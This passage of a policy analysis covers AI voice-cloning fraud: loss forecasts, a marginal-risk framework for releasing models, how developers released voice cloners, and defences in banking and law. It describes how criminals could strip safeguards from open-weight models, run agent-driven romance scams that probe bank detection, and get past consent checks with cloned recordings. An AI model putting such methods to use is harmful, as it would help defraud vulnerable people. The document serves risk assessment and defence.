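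Reported losses could have grown this fast for reasons other than AI, so the accurate total does not show that Deloitte was right about AI. To isolate AI's contribution, Deloitte would also have needed to forecast losses without generative AI. For example, if losses without it grew by 20% a year, they would reach $25.5 billion in 2027, and AI would account for the other $14.5 billion of the $40 billion.

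Deloitte's forecast for email fraud allows a more specific test, and it looks much less accurate. In its aggressive scenario, losses from AI-assisted email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027. All business email compromise, with or without AI, cost victims about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so total losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach that figure.

Deloitte has also published a forecast with slower growth, in which authorized fraud in the United States rises from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028. That is about 16% a year, half the rate in the earlier forecast. The two forecasts are compatible because the one with slower growth uses Federal Trade Commission data and covers only 20 types of fraud. But someone who quotes only the $40 billion figure is choosing the more alarming of Deloitte's two forecasts.

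### BCG's 90% fall in costs

In 2026, the consulting firm BCG estimated that the cost of running scams and fraud could fall by 90% or more once AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions on their own, can run them from start to finish. It estimated that successful scams and fraud could at least double as a result. BCG does not publish a calculation for either number or specify which costs it counts.

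In BCG's example, a criminal group removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and deploys thousands of agents to run romance scams. The agents find victims on social media, try different ways of winning their trust and copy whatever works. They also vary the payment requests to learn which transfers the bank's detection system catches. BCG wrote that models could not yet do all this, but expected them to be able to run scams lasting days or weeks within one to two years.

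Parts of the example already exist. In the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, chatbots befriended people for a week, and Squire's models ran a scam through to a simulated payment. Neither experiment included opening bank accounts or laundering money, and those costs limit how far the total can fall. Suppose a group spends $70 of every $100 on finding and persuading victims and $30 on accounts and laundering. If AI cuts the first part by 95% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to $33.50, a reduction of about two-thirds. AI could cut the total by 90% only if the tasks it can take over make up at least 90% of the group's spending.

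A 90% fall in costs also does not lead directly to a doubling of successful scams. A group with the same budget could make ten times as many attempts. If those attempts were otherwise as effective as before, a bank that now stops 70% of attempted fraud would have to stop 94% to limit losses to twice their current level, and 97% to keep them unchanged. Losses would grow less if the additional targets were harder to persuade, as Herley's theory predicts, or if groups ran out of accounts to receive the money.

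## What the evidence implies for releasing models

BCG's example of cheaper fraud begins with a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Total fraud losses are little help to a developer deciding whether to release such a model. The decision should depend on the marginal risk, which is the harm that release would add beyond what existing tools already make possible.

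### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, though the steps suit any release. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. The 2019 study of voice-cloning scams was clear about the threat and its assumptions, but hardly compared open models with closed ones or with other technology.

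The first step is to name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Voice-cloning fraud" is too broad. Someone who phones a grandmother in her grandson's voice needs a clip of the grandson and a story. The criminals who deceived Fideuram's chairman also needed to know which lawyer he trusted. An impostor who calls a bank may have to fool software instead of a person. A new model could help one of these criminals a great deal and the others hardly at all. The call to the grandmother serves as the example below.

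The second step is to establish the existing risk. Scammers posed as relatives long before they could clone voices. An executive at Pindrop told Axios that the pace and believability of these calls have fundamentally changed (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Scammers also already have access to voice-cloning tools. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that clones a voice from three seconds of speech.

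How much releasing a model would help scammers depends heavily on which existing tool it is compared with. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports how closely clones match the original speaker when the sample is noisy, as in a video of a party. The new model scored 76.1%, compared with 65.6% for Qwen3-TTS and 76.7% for Dots.TTS, another open-source model. Because Dots.TTS is already available, releasing the new model's weights would not give scammers better clones on this measure. If Qwen3-TTS were the best cloner available to them, the release would give them noticeably better clones from noisy recordings.

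Such scores also may not predict what deceives people. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-TTS and three other voice cloners on read, meeting, emotional and air-traffic-control speech. Their objective measures ranked the systems differently from how human listeners did, and the kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation as the choice of system. Qwen3-TTS was the most intelligible but did worse on rhythm and intonation, which might well matter more when a fraudster phones someone pretending to be their frightened grandson.

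Some defenses already exist. The grandmother can hang up and call her grandson, and her bank can check the payee's name or hold a large transfer. Deepfake detectors are less dependable because they make many more mistakes on recordings from the internet than in laboratory tests.

The analysis lacks data for the fourth step, evidence of added harm. Experiments show that voice clones deceive listeners, and a few large thefts probably involved them. But no published study appears to have measured how much more money people lost because of a particular voice model. British losses to impersonation fell while voice-cloning tools were improving, although payee checks may explain the fall.

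The fifth step is to assess how easily new defenses could follow. Kapoor and colleagues consider the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because defenders can run the same searches and have better access to their own systems. They consider it high for fake sexual images of real people, because open models run on ordinary laptops and make it easy to target a specific person. Voice-cloning tools also run on laptops and can target specific people, but the scammer still has to collect money, usually through a bank, and the bank can improve its checks without having to recognize the cloned voice.

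The last step is to state the assumptions, the most important of which is what limits scammers' income now. Better synthetic voices could add a lot to that income if too few people believe the scammers, but not if, as Herley argues, the scammers are short of accounts to receive the money.

### A simple decision rule

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits. A simple rule can add them. Release is worthwhile if

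B + G > A × (1 − r),

where B is the yearly value of the model's legitimate uses, G is the fraud that defenders prevent with its help, A is the additional fraud that criminals attempt because of it, and r is the share of those attempts that defenders stop. Every term has to be a comparison with the tools people already have. If a similar cloner is already available, both the benefits and the harm shrink.

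The table applies the rule to one voice cloner, with invented numbers in millions of pounds a year.

| Release | Legitimate value (B) | Defenders' gain (G) | Added attempts (A) | Share stopped (r) | Added loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with consent checks; similar open cloner exists | 5.0 | 0.2 | 3 | 60% | 1.2 | +4.0 |
| Open weights; similar open cloner exists | 7.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 4.0 | +3.5 |
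| Open weights; no similar cloner exists | 15.0 | 1.0 | 80 | 60% | 32.0 | −16.0 |

Open release passes the test in the second row, but hosting the model would still be better. Compared with hosting, open release adds £2.3 million in benefits and £2.8 million in losses. A developer should therefore compare all its options, not just check whether one is better than doing nothing.

The third row does not show a coordination problem. Suppose two developers have equivalent cloners and each expects the other to publish. Each can truthfully argue that its own release would add almost nothing, but if both publish, victims lose £32 million a year and everyone else gains £16 million. Marginal risk is a fair test of one developer's decision, but two developers can use it to justify an outcome that neither would have chosen alone.

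Some companies might prefer a simpler rule, such as releasing any model that adds less than £5 million in losses. Ten successive releases could then add £40 million in total without any of them breaking the rule, even if the last few had hardly any benefits.

### What developers decided

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a cautious release of Voice Engine, a model built in late 2022 that clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech. The model began to power ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023 and a service for developers that November. Both used only preset voices based on professional actors, while a few partners could test custom voices. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) announced that the company would not release the model widely for the time being because of the potential for misuse,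 particularly in an election year.

The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI added a watermark, a hidden signal for tracing audio back to the model, and monitored how partners used it. For any broad release, it also recommended a "no-go voice list" to block clones that sound too much like prominent people. Such a list could not protect people who aren't prominent, such as the grandson in the earlier example.

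More than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced "broader access" for eligible customers in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025). These customers now have to upload a recording of the speaker reading a set consent sentence, along with a sample in the same voice. All of OpenAI's developer customers can create a voice from a written description, which needs no consent recording because the voice is not supposed to copy anybody.

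Microsoft has taken several approaches to releasing voice models. Its *VALL-E Family* reports that the voice cloner VALL-E 2 matched human speech on two standard datasets, and says there were no plans to expand public access. It warns that people could use the model to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. But on August 25, 2025, according to its *VibeVoice* page, Microsoft published an open-source model that could generate 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code, having found uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not say whether these included fraud. The page kept a link to the model's weights, and nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. In December, Microsoft released a smaller model with voices only in a ready-made format "to mitigate deepfake risks", and asked anyone who wanted a custom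 voice to get in touch.

The French laboratory Kyutai became less restrictive about voice cloning. In July 2025, it released an open-weight speech model with hundreds of voices but withheld the part that clones new voices "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025). In January 2026, it released a model small enough to run on an ordinary processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, anyone who runs this model locally can clone a voice from any recording. Kyutai put the cloning weights behind an access gate, but a third party has republished the English ones without the gate. The license allowed redistribution but required the consent of anyone whose voice is cloned, a condition a fraudster can ignore.

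Mistral, another French company, has kept its voice-cloning component private. Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* offers open weights with 20 preset voices, but vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* guide explains that attempts to clone a voice fail because the public version lacks the necessary encoder. The encoder is commercially valuable, since Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that listeners in Mistral's tests preferred its clones to those of an ElevenLabs model 68.4% of the time. Mistral may therefore have had both safety and business reasons to withhold it.

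Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS with its voice-cloning ability intact, under a license that permits commercial use, saying it wanted to help community research and development. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* gives the model higher voice-similarity scores than an ElevenLabs model in all ten languages tested, but doesn't discuss misuse or safeguards. After this release, a developer who withheld a comparable model could no longer expect to keep voice cloning of this quality away from criminals.

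No published figures appear to connect any of these releases to fraud losses. In Britain, impersonation losses in the first half of 2026 seem to have stayed near their 2025 rate. That is weak evidence against a sudden surge, but we can infer little from it about slower effects or other countries.

### Consumer Reports' check of cloning companies

Hosting a model prevents misuse only if the host checks who uses it and for what. In 2025 the American consumer organization Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with products from six companies. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked the researchers to tick a box or make a similar statement confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better protections,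 but Consumer Reports considered the recorded consent statement that Descript required easy to bypass.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. It recommends that companies use technical means to confirm consent, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may violate existing consumer protection law.

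The test covers the creation of a clone, not what the companies do afterward, such as tracing a fraudulent recording to a paying customer. ElevenLabs, for example, partnered with the detection company Reality Defender at about the time of the investigation, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. But tracing helps investigators more than victims, and a criminal can open an account with stolen details.

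The findings change the baseline for judging other developers' releases. If a scammer could already clone a voice on a hosted service by ticking a consent box, then an open-weight model of the same quality mainly made cloning cheaper and harder to trace. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed models are safer without examining how well their safeguards work. But the poor safeguards at four companies are also a reason to improve them, and a regulator can demand a better consent check from a hosted service after launch.

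One developer's release of an open-weight voice cloner can weaken another's consent checks, even improved ones. Someone might be able to use the cloner to produce the consent recording in the victim's voice. OpenAI's comparison of the two recordings shows that both contain the same voice, but that would also be true of two clones. To catch this, a company would also have to detect synthetic speech or ask the speaker to respond to something unpredictable.

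### Which capabilities help defenders

General language models help both scammers and defenders, so withholding a model would deprive both groups of that help. Its developer can do more good by making it refuse criminal requests, since safeguards made a large difference in the tests by Mai and colleagues.

Voice cloners look much more one-sided, in fraudsters' favor. Defenders can use them to make fake speech for training detectors, but only detection companies need access for that. Banks can use preset or invented voices for automated assistants that answer calls and for decoys that keep scammers talking, since these seldom need to sound like a particular person. The gain to defenders, G in the formula, is therefore probably small.

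The total benefit could still be large, because most legitimate uses have nothing to do with fraud. OpenAI reports that doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. Microsoft mentions other possible beneficiaries, including people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, and people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), who gradually lose control of their muscles, including those used for speech.

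These uses differ in how much they depend on cloning.

| Use | Does it need a real person's voice? | Can the speaker record consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud to children | No | Not needed |
| A voice for someone who has never spoken | No, though it should be distinctive | Not needed |
| Translating a presenter's videos in the presenter's own voice | Yes | Yes |
| Restoring a lost voice | Yes | Perhaps not |

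Preset voices, or voices made from descriptions, can meet the first two needs. The last need matters most to the people who have it, but the usual safeguard suits it least. A patient who can no longer speak fluently may be unable to read OpenAI's consent sentence aloud, and an old recording of the patient will not contain it. A hospital could confirm the patient's identity and consent instead. This would preserve the benefit without making the cloner available to everyone, provided the hospital or the developer pays for the extra work.

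Voice restoration is thus a good argument for making cloning available to patients, but a weaker one for open weights. Open weights do let patients keep using a model on their own computers if the company closes the service or raises the price, and patients do not have to send their recordings to anyone.

### Hosted, staged or open

The main advantage of a hosted model is that its developer can monitor and withdraw it. Suppose a developer thinks a voice model has an 80% chance of adding £4 million a year to fraud losses and a 20% chance of adding £40 million, and that its legitimate uses are worth £7.5 million a year in either case. Over five years, open release would bring expected benefits of £37.5 million and expected losses of £56 million, for an expected net loss of £18.5 million. Hosting the model, and withdrawing it after one year if the losses prove high, would reduce the expected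 benefits to £31.5 million and the expected losses to £24 million, for an expected net gain of £7.5 million.

This calculation assumes that the developer learns within a year which case it is in, which is unlikely at present because developers and banks each see only part of a fraud. Banks could help by passing recordings from confirmed frauds to the developers of hosted models, who could check them for watermarks. The watermarks would have to survive a phone line, so developers would need to test them on compressed calls first.

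Staged access gives some people a model, or a warning about it, before others. OpenAI showed Voice Engine to policymakers from the summer of 2023, and in March 2024 it publicly urged banks to phase out voice authentication. Such a warning is useful if banks act on it, but UK Finance still credited voice biometrics with helping to reduce telephone banking losses in 2025. Perhaps the British systems can resist cloned voices, or few fraudsters have tried using them yet. Developers could give a better warning by letting banks test their own systems against a model before its release and report how often its cloned voices were accepted.

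Kapoor and colleagues recount that OpenAI had earlier released the language model GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, between February and November 2019, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. The early fears may have been exaggerated, or the misuse may have gone undetected. A developer learns from a staged release only if it decides in advance what to look for and what finding would delay the next stage.

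Developers cannot recall open weights after releasing them, but the case for open weights is substantial. Kapoor and colleagues argue that they encourage competition, allow outside researchers to examine a model, and let organizations adapt it without sending away sensitive data. A small bank could run a language model on its customers' messages without showing them to an AI company. Fraud researchers could repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which they cannot do once a company has retired it. The developer of a voice model can keep many of these benefits by doing as Mistral did, publishing the preset voices and withholding the cloning component.

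The case for restricting open release is that once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. Opponents reply that criminals already have good open voice cloners, so withholding another inconveniences only honest users. This reply is convincing for a model about as good as those already available, but much less so for a real advance, such as a cloner that could hold a live, emotional conversation in a relative's voice from a few seconds of bad audio. Even if a competitor would match it within a year, withholding it could give banks enough time to change their checks.

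### Fraud in safety frameworks and law

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, whereas fraud harms many people by comparatively small amounts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It sets none for fraud, so OpenAI is left to address fraud through its usage policies and product safeguards.

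The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no threshold for fraud losses either. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter for each unit of data, so a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of the largest Qwen3-TTS, would need about a quadrillion units to reach that level. Alibaba reports using five million hours of speech, which comes to about 225 billion units at the model's lower rate of 12.5 per second. A computing threshold will therefore miss voice cloners, which can be very small.

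The Act also requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to synthetic audio, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These rules help when the provider controls the software. A criminal running an altered copy can leave out the mark and will not disclose the deepfake.

Regulators could set a threshold for fraud, but it would have to be based on something measurable before release, which rules out added losses. A more practical test would be whether people listening over a phone line find that a model clones voices from short samples noticeably better than any model already open. If it does, regulators could require the developer to warn banks and release the model in stages, without banning it.

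### Strengthening payments instead

Restricting a model affects only the fraud that needs it, while a better payment check works against any method of deception. In the invented example, fraudsters already attempt £100 million a year by imitating voices, and banks stop 60%. Withholding one more open voice-cloning model prevents £10 million in attempts and £4 million in losses. If the developer releases it and banks raise their interception rate to 65%, losses on the £110 million fall from £44 million to £38.5 million, a saving of £5.5 million. The better check would also stop some frauds by people who imitate voices without AI.

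Such improvements cost money, as the British reimbursement rule did, and they delay honest payments. They also do not stop money that leaves by other routes, such as cash that a victim hands to a courier.

Barr would combine better checks with other ways of making fraud harder or riskier for criminals: more sharing of fraud data among banks, heavier penalties for using generative AI to commit fraud, and more action against the organizations that profit upstream. Data sharing seems the most promising, since Project Hertha's simulation found a gain from it. Heavier penalties will do little about criminals whom police cannot reach, including many who run scam compounds abroad. Barr also advises customers to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel. This costs almost nothing and works even against a perfect clone, but customers have to remember to do it when they are frightened.

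Phone networks could intervene before that moment. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, banned robocalls that use AI-generated voices, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. Scammers are already breaking the law, so the ban mostly affects legitimate callers and what networks may block. Blocking calls from spoofed numbers would probably help more, because it doesn't require analyzing the voice.

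Liability determines who has a financial reason to prevent fraud. Britain's reimbursement rule makes payment firms cover the loss. The phone network that carried the call and the company that sold the voice clone pay nothing, although either might have prevented the fraud more cheaply. Lawmakers could make a voice-cloning company share the loss if it skipped a reasonable consent check. They could not easily do the same to the developer of an open-weight model, because the victim would first have to prove which model the caller had used.
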